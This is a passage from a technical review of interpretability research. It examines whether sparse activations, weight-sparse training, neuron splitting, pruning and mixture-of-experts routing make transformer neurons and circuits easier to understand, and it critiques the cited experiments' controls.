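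Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from sparsity, not width. That is right for the comparison at $M=32$, but they report no score for a narrow model limited to eight active neurons. In a layer of 256 neurons, each would have to fire about 32 times as often on average as in a layer of 8,192, and might have to represent several features. Sparsity may produce this gain only when there are many neurons to choose from.

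In another test of width, the researchers trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse model's layers, which has 8,192. Each neuron in the copy drew most of its activity from roughly 150 of the original neurons, and one of them mixed features for body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. We would expect this if polysemantic neurons come from squeezing many features into a small layer. However, the copy differed from the original in more than width, because it had no limit on active neurons.

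A small set of neurons in the sparse model was often enough to reproduce a whole prediction. For 15 of 16 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the right word at least 95% of the probability it had in the full model, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. The team did not report the same search for a dense model, so we can't tell how much of this result is due to the sparse model's design.

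### The price of sparsity

Limiting the number of active neurons makes the model worse at predicting text, and adding neurons makes it better. Korznikov and colleagues fitted the loss on held-out text across the 35 models with

$$L(M,K) = c\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}, \qquad c \approx 1.70.$$

Suppose we cut $K$ from 64 to 8 and want to keep the loss the same. The cut multiplies the loss by $8^{0.015} \approx 1.03$, so it rises by about 3%. Doubling the width multiplies it by $2^{-0.038} \approx 0.974$, a fall of about 2.6%, so we need slightly more than a doubling. To cancel the two changes exactly, the widths must satisfy

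$$\left(\frac{M_{\text{new}}}{M_{\text{old}}}\right)^{0.038} = 8^{0.015}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{M_{\text{new}}}{M_{\text{old}}} = 8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3.$$

This figure is less certain than it looks, because the exponents are so small that a minor error in the loss corresponds to a large error in width. Across the exponents' confidence intervals, the factor ranges from about 1.9 to 3.0. For the model with $M=32$ and $K=8$, the formula gives a loss of about 1.44, while the measured loss was 1.466. By the same formula, closing this gap of less than 2% would take about 1.6 times the width.

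The factor of 2.3 also applies to a model that is already very sparse, since a limit of 64 at $M=32$ leaves fewer than 1% of the neurons active. The dense model with about the same loss as the main sparse model has $M=4$, so going from no limit to eight active neurons took eight times as many neurons and MLP weights. Most of the output weights have no effect on a given token, but the network still has to compute every neuron's input to find the eight largest.

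Very wide and sparse layers also leave some neurons almost unused. The researchers call a neuron dead if it fires on fewer than one in a million tokens of held-out text, and during training they regularly gave new random weights to neurons that hardly ever fired. Even so, with $K=8$, 3.5% of neurons were dead at $M=32$ and 22.9% at $M=64$. Doubling the width therefore gave only about 1.6 times as many working neurons.

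All 35 models started from the same random seed. The confidence intervals for the description scores reflect the choice of neurons, not how much a second training run would differ. The models are also tiny, and children's stories need few abstract concepts. Korznikov and colleagues see the fitted law as a path towards larger readable models, but nobody has yet shown that the law holds at that size.

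### Features hidden in weak activations

An earlier attempt to make neurons readable shows what can go wrong in larger models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, left the width alone and changed the function that the MLP applies to its neurons. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each value by its share in a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one and gives most of the total to the largest:

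$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x).$$

The function leaves a signal on a single neuron, such as $(4,0,0,0)$, almost unchanged, but shrinks a signal spread evenly over four neurons, such as $(1,1,1,1)$, to a quarter of its size. This penalises features that spread over several neurons, so training should tend to give important features a neuron of their own.

On its own, SoLU made neurons much more readable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. The team recovered this loss by following SoLU with layer normalisation, which rescales the whole list of activations to a standard size. In blinded tests, they spent a minute or two on each neuron and looked for a single rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they found one for about 60% of neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models. In the largest model, with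 64 layers and 50 billion weights, the gain was much smaller, from 33% to 42%.

Unfortunately, the normalisation step can undo the penalty. If a spread-out signal is the only one present, SoLU makes all of its values small, and the normalisation scales them up again. The softmax divides every value by the same total, and this division cancels out completely:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x \cdot e^{x}).$$

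The factor $e^x$ still amplifies large values relative to small ones, so some pressure to represent each feature with a single neuron remains. But features that share neurons can survive as weak activations and still affect the output. Elhage and colleagues examined a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the normalisation, many more of its weak activations were unrelated to those words. The check was informal and unblinded, but it fits the fact that performance recovered when features had a way to share neurons. The team suspected that SoLU had made some features easier to read and others harder to find. They later became more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations, especially when a design encourages those activations to look clean.

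The Sparse Transformer avoids part of this problem because TopK sets most activations to exactly zero, and rescaling a zero leaves it at zero. The eight neurons that stay active can still fire weakly for unrelated reasons. The description test rarely includes these weak activations because it samples examples in proportion to how strongly the neuron fires. Korznikov and colleagues display a neuron that fires most strongly on the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising. At about a tenth of that strength, it also fires on ordinary words such as "that" and "it", sometimes in sentences where nothing surprising follows.

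## What happens when a network gets more neurons but no more connections?

Widening an ordinary layer adds connections as well as neurons. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, a layer with 32 times as many neurons also had 32 times as many weights, so we can't tell which of the two made its neurons slightly easier to describe. To separate the two effects, a researcher can spread the same number of nonzero weights over more neurons.

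Suppose a layer has 100 inputs, 100 neurons and 1,000 nonzero weights. There are 10,000 possible positions for the weights, and each neuron connects to ten inputs on average. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons but still only 1,000 nonzero weights, there are a million possible positions, and each neuron connects to one input on average. The wider layer might be easier to understand for two reasons. Training can select from far more wirings (specifying one takes about 11,400 bits instead of 4,700), and a neuron with fewer inputs is less able to mix features.

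### Splitting neurons in a small network

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested this on a logical task where they knew the right features. The input has 32 true-or-false variables in eight groups of four, called clauses. The network should answer "true" if at least one clause has all four variables true. One neuron can detect a clause if it has equal positive weights on the four variables and a bias negative enough that three true variables don't activate it.

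This goes wrong when a neuron serves two clauses. Suppose it has a weight of 1 on all eight variables and a bias of −3. One complete clause gives $4-3=1$, but so do two true variables from each clause, which should not count. A network with eight neurons could give every clause its own, but the one that Kong and colleagues trained had clear weight patterns for only four of the eight clauses. It got 78.7% of the test cases right. They then split its neurons as follows:

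1. Train the dense network until it has nearly stopped improving.
2. Replace each neuron with $\alpha$ copies and divide its inputs among them, so that each copy keeps a different part of the incoming weights. With $\alpha = 2$, eight neurons with 32 inputs each become 16 neurons with 16 inputs each, and there are still 256 incoming weights.
3. Give every copy the original neuron's bias and outgoing weight. This adds eight outgoing weights, so set the eight smallest weights in the network to zero to get back to the original total.
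4. Fix the positions of the zeros and continue training. The dense network gets the same amount of extra training.

Accuracy rose to 99.4% when the researchers kept the variables of each clause together, and to 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random. The random split is the more important result because splitting by clause gives the network part of the answer, and in most real tasks nobody knows the features in advance. With a random split, the gain can only come from the new structure.

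Kong and colleagues explain the gain by counting collisions, meaning neurons that read every variable of two different clauses. Suppose each clause has $k$ variables and each neuron reads a random $1/\alpha$ of the inputs. A neuron then reads all of two given clauses with probability of about $\alpha^{-2k}$. There are $\alpha$ times as many neurons as before, so the expected number of collisions changes by a factor of

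$$\alpha\cdot\alpha^{-2k} = \alpha^{-(2k-1)}.$$

For $\alpha=2$ and $k=4$, this factor is 1/128. The approximation assumes very many variables. With 32 variables, the exact factor is about 1/409.

Random splitting also has a cost, because a neuron becomes less likely to read all of even one clause. By the same approximation, the number of neurons that could detect a given clause on their own falls by a factor of $\alpha^{k-1}$, or 8 in this case. The network started with only eight neurons. If we split each neuron's inputs into random halves, a given clause has about a 43% chance that no neuron reads all four of its variables. The network can still combine several neurons to detect it, but this is presumably less reliable, and may be why the random split did worse than the split by clause. To keep the chance of missing any of $C$ clauses below $\epsilon$, Kong and colleagues derive the condition

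$$r > \alpha^{k-1}\ln(C/\epsilon),$$

where $r$ is the original number of neurons. For eight clauses and a 5% risk, this requires about 41 neurons.

A random split can therefore reduce interference while scattering a feature over more neurons, and a measure of interference may not show the scattering. In shorter training runs, the team added up the capacity of the eight clauses, using the measure from Scherlis and colleagues. The total, which could be at most eight, was 3.9 for the dense network, 7.0 after a split by clause and 6.8 after a random split. The two splits score almost the same on this measure, although splitting by clause consistently gave higher accuracy.

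The method also helped small image classifiers, mainly when they had very few neurons. On photographs of clothing, a random split raised accuracy from 63.5% to 79.8% in a network with three neurons, but only from 85.2% to 86.1% in one with ten. The researchers also tried to keep related inputs together, using the dense network's weights to guess which were related. This did about as well as a random split, so the guesses probably missed the true features.

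Adding neurons is not enough by itself. Kong and colleagues built control networks with the same numbers of neurons and nonzero weights but let the copies' inputs overlap, and these networks generally did worse. The collision argument does not explain this, because it also applies when inputs overlap. The team did not test transformers or check whether people found the split neurons easier to understand.

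### Transformers with almost all weights at zero

Gao and colleagues tested the idea in language models and let training determine where the connections go. At each training step, a standard optimiser updates all the weights, then the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight still receives the next update, so it can return if the update makes it large enough. The model starts dense, and the share of weights kept gradually falls during training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The researchers also limited activations so that only about a quarter were nonzero at any point in the network, which could account for some of the benefit.

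The 16-fold reduction in circuit size compares a sparse and a dense model with similar overall loss. In an experiment more relevant to the question of added freedom, the team varied width and kept the number of layers constant. Allowing fewer nonzero weights at a given width made circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model without changing the number of nonzero weights both made circuits smaller and improved its predictions.

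This is good evidence that more choice about where connections go can make a model easier to understand. A wider model can do whatever a narrower one does by leaving its extra neurons unconnected, so it should be able to perform at least as well. Doubling the width of a transformer also roughly quadruples the number of possible positions for weights and halves the average number of connections per neuron. We can't tell from the experiment how much each of these contributed to the smaller circuits.

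### How the quote-closing circuit works

The circuit that closes a Python string has 12 nodes and nine connections, few enough to follow by hand. It handles strings that open with a bracket and a quotation mark, which together form a single token.

In the first MLP layer, the neuron that detects this token is positive for both single and double quotation marks. The neuron that records the type is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.

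An attention head in a much later layer uses both numbers. A head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position, attends most where their product is largest, and copies a *value* from there. In this circuit, the query at the end of the string is always the same positive number and the key comes from the detector, so the head attends to the opening mark. The value comes from the neuron that records the type. A positive value makes a double quotation mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

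The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between these two neurons and two attention channels and the rest of the model. The other 32 presumably matter for other text, so the circuit explains this behaviour without fully explaining the neurons. Some, but not all, of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning across all the training text.

The other two circuits that Gao and colleagues worked out by hand are less tidy. The circuit for nested lists uses six channels with 283 connections, and the parts the team left out of its description have another 1,217. The circuit that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string uses seven channels with 100 connections. The researchers think the nested-list circuit, and perhaps the variable-type one, would be hard to trace without knowing the task beforehand. They chose all three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day of work on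 each.

The tasks are also simple, since each is a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. On the harder ones, the model often still spreads a concept over several nodes that also do other things. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition might be useful to the model no matter how wide it is. Alternatively, their models may be too narrow, because they have thousands of units per layer while large sparse autoencoders have millions.

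### Does the full model use these circuits?

A small circuit can mislead us if the full model does the task differently. For the post *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained new weight-sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the original result. On two of three tasks, the sparse models needed fewer nodes than a dense one to reach the same performance. On the third, only some of the sparse models needed fewer nodes, and the difference was smaller.

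Drori then gave the pruning procedure a nonsense task, in which the right answer was "is" after a sentence beginning with a male name and "when" after one beginning with a female name. There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about ten nodes. The larger size of the nonsense circuit is somewhat reassuring, but ideally pruning would have found no such circuit. A search that can choose which of thousands of nodes to remove can apparently create behaviour that the full model doesn't have.

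The real tasks had similar problems. In one pronoun circuit, an attention head attended strongly to the name when the full model ran. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the same head attended equally to every word. The circuit still got the answer right because the head copied values only from nodes that respond to names. Someone who studied only the pruned circuit would not learn that the model finds the name by attending to it.

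Pruned circuits can also behave differently from the full model on new inputs. One task was to choose the pronoun for the first of two people in a sentence, and the examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman. A circuit could therefore succeed by using the second person's gender and choosing the opposite pronoun. When Drori tested sentences about two people of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong, so they must have used the shortcut.

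Layer normalisation may account for part of this. Removing most nodes shrinks the total signal, and the normalisation scales up what is left, so a few nodes can have an effect that took many in the full model. Drori found much larger circuits after holding the scaling at the full model's values. But this did not reliably solve the problem, since it made circuits generalise better in one model and worse in another.

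These results apply less directly to the original circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Drori suspects that using averages gives more faithful circuits but requires about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues also used their nested-list circuit to predict a failure of the full model, which would be surprising if the circuit were an artefact. Drori objects to the pruning, not to sparse training, and it is still unknown whether sparse models would keep their advantage if the search required faithful circuits.

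### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test avoids this problem because it removes one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model. For each weight, a language model wrote 100 short programs to recognise where the weight matters, and the researchers checked the best one on new text. They ran the test on one of the OpenAI models, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's work, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

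| Model | Same text | One new sample | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Without tests on new text, the dense models would have looked much better than they are. The pass rate of Drori's sparse model is less than twice the dense model's in the first column, but more than six times the dense model's in the last. Real differences between weights explained 85–90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models but 47% in Pythia-70m, where the rest depended on which text the researchers happened to use.

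Percentages understate the difference for anyone who wants to explain a whole model. About 98% of the weights in Drori's sparse model are zero, so for every 100 nonzero weights it has, the dense model has about 5,000. At the rates in the last column, about 90 of the sparse model's 100 weights lack a reliable description, compared with about 4,900 of the dense model's 5,000. More of the dense model's weights have reliable descriptions (about 75 against 10), but they make up a much smaller share of its weights. The two models share an architecture but may not predict text equally well, so the comparison doesn't control for performance.

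Single weights can also reveal detail that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in the OpenAI model fires mostly on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The programs for these weights distinguish one-, two- and three-digit numbers, among other things, so the label "detects numbers" is correct but coarse.

Most of the programs check only the current token or its neighbours, so the pass rates may be too low. A weight that matters only inside an unfinished string, for example, would probably fail even if a person could easily describe its role. But a passing program shows only *when* a weight matters, not what it does. The rates also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the programs, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

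### The cost, and cheaper alternatives

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Better engineering could remove some of this waste. Many neurons die during training, for instance, and training still computes updates for all the weights that are zero. Drori's code trains about three times faster than the original. But Gao and colleagues do not expect scattered connections ever to be as efficient as dense ones, and they doubt that anyone will train a leading model this way. In a November 2026 survey of the field, Barez and colleagues say it is still difficult to keep models legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

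One shortcut is to delete most of the weights from a trained dense model. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tried this on image transformers, setting 70% or 90% of the weights to zero and then training the models further to recover accuracy. For each of 100 types of object, Zhang searched for the smallest set of nodes that reproduced the model's decisions about it. These circuits were slightly larger after pruning, containing between 15.6% and 15.9% of all nodes, compared with 15.0% in the dense model.

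The pruned models' circuits had three to nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. The 16-fold figure also counts connections, but that probably doesn't fully explain it, because Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two tasks. Unlike the models of Gao and colleagues, Zhang's models classify images, gained no extra neurons, and became sparse only after training. Zhang suspects that the timing matters, because training can organise a computation around sparse connections, while pruning removes pieces from a computation that is already organised differently. Training the same image models with sparse weights from the start would test this.

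Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, also start from a trained model, but they add units. They replace a weight matrix $W$ with a product of two sparse matrices,

$$W \approx AB,$$

which puts a new layer of units in the middle. Each new unit reads from a few inputs through $A$ and writes to a few outputs through $B$. The method chooses the factors so that the product has nearly the same effect as $W$ on a sample of text, with a fixed total number of nonzero entries.

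Yan and colleagues did this for all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. After brief further training, the decomposed model's loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a weight-sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. Their method used 20.6 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were about equally good. On the other two, removing the circuit barely reduced performance in the model trained from scratch but did reduce it in the decomposed model.

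The circuits seem to be smaller because the connections are sparse. When the team split a matrix into two dense factors that reproduced it exactly, the circuits needed more connections. The decomposed GPT-2 still has about 32% as many nonzero weights as the dense one, far more than the models of Gao and colleagues. The method also reduced circuit size in Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights, but the researchers replaced only one matrix in that model. They warn against assuming that each new unit has one meaning.

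*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) instead leaves the weights dense and reduces the connections between tokens. It adds an on/off gate to every link between two tokens in every attention head. The model uses the query and the key to compute the probability that a gate is open. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the loss. The pressure to close gates increases while the loss is below the limit and eases when the loss goes above it.

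The smallest GPT-2 model kept 0.22% of its attention links while its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. The passages used for GPT-2 were 64 tokens long, which gives 2,080 pairs of a token with itself or an earlier one, so 0.22% is about five links per head. OLMo-7B, with seven billion weights, kept 0.44% of its links while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

Circuits also became smaller. Explaining 90% of the model's preference for the right answer took 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5 to 97 times fewer connections in the sparse models. In a task where GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, the number of heads fell from 61 to nine. Draye and colleagues ranked components by their individual effects instead of searching for the combination that performs best, so their circuits are probably less vulnerable to Drori's objection.

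This method takes much less compute than training a weight-sparse model, and it already works on a fairly large model. But it simplifies only how information moves between tokens. It doesn't train MLP neurons to represent fewer features, so they may be as hard to interpret as before.

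## Are neurons inside routed experts easier to read than neurons in a dense layer?

Weight-sparse training makes models more expensive, so companies have little commercial reason to adopt it. Mixture-of-experts layers make large models cheaper to run, and many leading models already use them. Such a layer can have more than ten times as many neurons as it uses on any one token. Experiments by Korznikov and colleagues suggest that neurons are easier to describe when there are many of them and few are active. If so, mixture-of-experts models might be easier to read even though nobody designed them to be.

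### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

The layer replaces one MLP with $N$ smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router gives every expert a score, usually by multiplying the residual stream $x$ by a learned matrix. The layer then runs only the $a$ experts with the highest scores. In a common version, a softmax turns their scores $s_i$ into weights $g_i$ that add up to one, and the layer outputs the weighted sum

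$$y = \sum_{i\ \text{selected}} g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\ \text{selected}} e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the layer runs the top two. The first gets a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27. The other two contribute nothing, so the model doesn't have to compute them. Some designs also have a shared expert, which runs on every token.

The router learns together with the experts, which can go wrong early in training. An expert that receives few tokens learns little, so the router has even less reason to choose it. To prevent this, developers often add a load-balancing loss,

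$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives it, and $\alpha$ is a small constant such as 0.01. With one expert per token and perfectly even use, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is $1/N$ and the loss is $\alpha$. If the router sends everything to one expert with near certainty, the loss is close to $\alpha N$. This keeps all the experts in use, but it might also push unrelated kinds of text into the same expert.

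Unlike the neurons described so far, those in most current experts and many dense layers each multiply two numbers computed from the input. One of the numbers acts as a gate that is close to zero unless the pattern it detects is present. The product can be positive or negative, so one neuron can represent a different thing for each sign.

### Two ways to make a fair comparison

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion total parameters and uses 3.3 billion of them, its active parameters, on each token, according to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026). Each layer has 128 experts, eight of which are active per token. Each expert has 768 neurons, so a layer has 98,304 neurons and runs 6,144 of them on each token.

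A mixture-of-experts model and a dense model with the same number of active parameters use about the same amount of computation per token, but the mixture-of-experts model has many more neurons, so any advantage could come from the extra neurons and not from routing. If the two models instead have the same number of total parameters, they take up the same amount of memory, but the dense model does much more computation per token. They can still have different numbers of neurons. OLMoE-1B-7B and the dense OLMo-7B both have about seven billion parameters, but OLMoE has about 1.05 million neurons and OLMo-7B about 350,000.

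### Experts in a toy model

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) adapted the toy model of superposition to experts. Each expert compresses the whole list of features into $m$ hidden values and reconstructs the list from them, and a router selects which expert's reconstruction to use. One comparison, with 20 features, was between a dense network with six hidden dimensions and a mixture of three experts with two hidden dimensions each, with one expert active at a time.

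Any two features could interfere in the dense network, but in the mixture they could interfere only if the same expert represented both, so the table of overlaps split into three separate blocks. The two networks represented a similar number of features, ten in the dense one and eight in the mixture.

The team then used 100 equally important features and divided 20 hidden dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network represented the most features per dimension. The mixtures tended to stay near one feature per dimension, and the number fell as experts were added. Their reconstruction loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 higher than the dense network's, although the gap narrowed with more experts. One likely reason for the higher loss is that the mixtures used only four or five dimensions on any one input, while the dense network used all 20.

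The mixtures therefore had less interference partly because they represented fewer features. A small experiment with language models found something similar. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model with the same number of active parameters, then fitted one dictionary of features to both. They found 3,226 features specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models have more specialised features, but the 910 features fired more often than the shared ones, which could equally mean that they are broader. The team did not read the features to check.

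The trend with more experts in the toy model is also less certain than the difference from the dense network. The measure of features per dimension is

$$\frac{1}{a}\sum_{e} p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m},$$

where $\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of expert $e$'s squared weights, roughly the number of features it represents. The paper describes $p_e$ both as the probability that the layer uses expert $e$ and as the expert's average weight after routing. The probabilities add up to $a$, but the weights add up to one. If the team used the weights, dividing by $a$ would lower the score whenever several experts run at once, even if each expert was as crowded as before. The networks with 4, 10 and 20 experts ran one, two and five at a time, so this could account for some of the trend. It does not affect the comparison between the dense network and the one with four experts.

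In another experiment, the team kept the number of active parameters constant and added experts to networks with two or three features. The dense networks showed the same sharp phase changes as the original toy model. With more experts, the changes became gradual and features shared dimensions less. The reduced sharing is unsurprising because each added expert brings new dimensions.

Routing also did not remove superposition. Among 1,000 experts from larger toy networks with standard starting weights, 461 represented no feature cleanly. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson describe a mixture that would have no superposition, but it would require one expert for every combination of features that can be active together. With 100 features, five active at a time, the mixture would require about 75 million experts.

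These results don't directly show whether neurons become readable. The team calls a mixture "more monosemantic" when its features interfere less, and explicitly says that it did not try to align features with neurons.

### Searching for concepts in expert neurons

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for readable neurons in real models. They used the sparse probes of Gurnee and colleagues on six dense and six mixture-of-experts models, with 58 concepts such as "adverb", "inside a LaTeX fraction" and "Python import". The procedure for each concept was as follows:

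1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept.
2. For an expert, keep only the tokens that the router sends to it. For a dense layer, keep all of them.
3. Find the $k$ neurons whose average activation differs most between examples and non-examples, and train a linear classifier on them with three quarters of the tokens.
4. Calculate the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, on the remaining quarter.
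5. Repeat this for every layer and every expert, and report the best score.

The experts did better than dense layers in all four categories of concept. The gap was largest at $k=1$, where a single expert neuron often gave a nearly perfect score, while dense models usually needed several neurons to do well. OLMoE also clearly beat OLMo-7B, which uses about five times as many parameters on each token. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs two of its eight experts, did noticeably worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs eight of 128. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparser routing leads to less polysemantic neurons.

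### How much could the search explain?

The best score depends on how many scores it is picked from. The researchers pick it from a few dozen layers in a dense model, but from hundreds or thousands of experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

| Model | Active / total experts per layer | Layers or experts searched | Neurons searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 | 352,256 |
| Qwen3-4B | dense | 36 | 350,208 |
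| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 / 8 | 256 | 3,670,016 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 / 64 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 / 128 | 6,144 | 4,718,592 |

A larger search can find a truly better neuron, which is a real advantage for someone looking for a particular concept. But it can also find one that scores well by chance. If the router spreads tokens evenly, an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B receives about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, and its test set contains about 78. If every expert had a probe with a true accuracy of 90%, each probe would have a $0.9^{78}$, or about 0.00027, chance of getting all 78 tokens right, so we would expect one or two perfect scores among 6,144 experts. If each layer of a 36-layer dense model had such a probe, tested on 1,250 tokens, the best score would be only about 92%.

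Most experts will not have a 90% accurate probe for a given concept, so the real effect is probably smaller. It could be larger for experts that receive only a few tokens, and the method description includes no minimum number. Luck might also contribute to the trend with sparser routing, because Qwen3-30B-A3B has 24 times as many experts as Mixtral and each receives a smaller share of the tokens. The two models also differ in training, and the team ran Mixtral with its weights rounded to 8 bits.

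### How much could the router explain?

The second step can also raise the scores, because it changes the mix of tokens. The researchers start with equal numbers of examples and non-examples, but the router may send an expert mostly examples. Consider a classifier that ignores its neuron and always answers "yes". If a share $q$ of the tokens are examples, its precision is $q$ and its recall is 1, so

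$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1+q}.$$

This gives 0.67 for a balanced set but 0.95 if 90% of the tokens are examples. An expert that mostly receives punctuation could therefore score very well for "punctuation" even if none of its neurons distinguished punctuation from anything else. The procedure reports the best expert, so it would tend to pick such cases. The score would be high at $k=1$ and hardly rise with more neurons, a pattern that Herbst and colleagues interpret as a sign of monosemantic neurons.

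The filter is arguably fair because an expert's neurons never run on the tokens the filter removes. If a neuron would respond to both adverbs and dates, but the router never sends its expert any dates, then in practice the neuron responds only to adverbs. Together, the router and the neuron would make the model easier to read, but that would not justify counting an expert's score when its neuron contributes nothing.

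The researchers included some useful controls. They used separate tokens for training and testing, chose the best layer for dense models too, and used the OLMo pair to check that total parameters did not explain the gap. However, OLMoE still had three times as many neurons and 32 times as many attempts as OLMo-7B, and it also had the router's filter. The method description does not mention rebalancing the tokens after filtering.

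In further tests, the researchers could choose the best expert on one set of tokens and score it on another, and compare each score with that of a classifier that always answers "yes". They could also test dense neurons on the same filtered tokens to measure how much easier the filter makes the task.

Another useful control is to scramble the experts' identities. Bistras and Johnson (2026) did this in *The Router Already Knows*, in a different experiment on Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a Google model with 128 routed experts per layer. They gave each expert in one layer its own small dictionary of features, and together the dictionaries explained 52% of the variance in the experts' outputs. When they randomly reassigned experts to dictionaries for each new text, the figure fell to 39%. So the identity of the active experts carries a lot of information, though some of it comes from geometry, because each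 expert can write to at most a quarter of the residual stream's dimensions. The experiment did not test whether anyone could understand the features.

### A stricter test with two-word phrases

A good probe score also doesn't guarantee that a neuron represents the concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, probed for 1,500 two-word phrases such as "social security". The non-examples contained only one of the two words in the relevant position, so a neuron that responded to "security" alone would not be enough. For each phrase, they picked the best single neuron from the first six layers and looked at the text that most strongly activated it.

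In the dense Qwen 3 4B, the best neuron in each layer ranked a random example above a random non-example about 95% of the time on average. But the text that activated the chosen neuron most strongly contained the phrase in only 0.6% of cases, and in the dense Gemma 3 4B it never did. The neurons must have responded to something else that separated the test examples well enough.

Neurons in the routed experts of Gemma 4 26B-A4B had ranking scores no better than those of Qwen 3 4B, but their strongest text contained the phrase in 20.1% of cases. The phrase appeared in 0.9% of cases for a second group of neurons in the same model, apparently those of the shared expert.

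This is better evidence for readable expert neurons than the original probe scores. The routed experts still had about nine times as many neurons per layer as Qwen 3 4B, but the result is probably not luck, since a neuron's strongest activation is very unlikely to fall on one particular phrase by accident. However, the extra neurons might be the cause, because a model with more neurons can use some of them for rare phrases. Researchers would need a dense model with as many neurons to separate this from the effect of routing. Even in the routed experts, about 80% of the phrases failed the test.

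### Mixed neurons inside experts

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found reason to think that many active neurons in these models are still polysemantic. They traced which neurons influenced the predictions of two other mixture-of-experts models and examined a few of the resulting circuits by hand. Neurons in the shared expert were important and largely polysemantic. One routed expert often dominated a layer, and its influential neurons had similar themes. The researchers tentatively suggest that neurons within an expert are polysemantic and that a feature corresponds to a combination of a few of them.

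This contradicts Herbst and colleagues less directly than it seems to. At $k=1$, their procedure selects the best neuron for each of 58 concepts, or at most 58 of the 4.7 million neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Those neurons could all be clean while most of the others are mixed, and Herbst and colleagues do not claim that experts are entirely monosemantic. Shabalin and Piotrowski started from the neurons that mattered for a particular prediction, which tells us more about what someone would find when tracing the model's behaviour. However, they looked at far fewer cases and did not score how mixed the neurons were.

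The shared expert could matter a great deal. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced 23 short prompts through Gemma 4 and found that the routed experts in most layers rarely had more than half of the influence. They say this may reflect a problem with their tracing method. If the finding is correct, much of the computation would remain unexplained even if the neurons in the routed experts were readable.

There is also reason to expect neurons within an expert to mix features, because routing switches whole groups of neurons on or off but does not limit how many are active within a selected group. Qwen3-30B-A3B can have 6,144 active neurons in a layer, while Korznikov and colleagues' main model allows eight. *RouterInterp* presents evidence that an expert handles a collection of separate, narrow features, so features that have little in common may have to share its neurons.

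Yang et al., in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, treat a mixture-of-experts layer as one very wide, sparse MLP. Their design, MoE-X, forces sparse activations within each expert, and its router favours the experts with the sparsest activations. They report that MoE-X predicts text better than GPT-2 and is more interpretable than sparse autoencoders. The result fits the view that routing alone is not enough to make neurons separate their features, although MoE-X changes both the experts and the router.

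### When experts write to the same place

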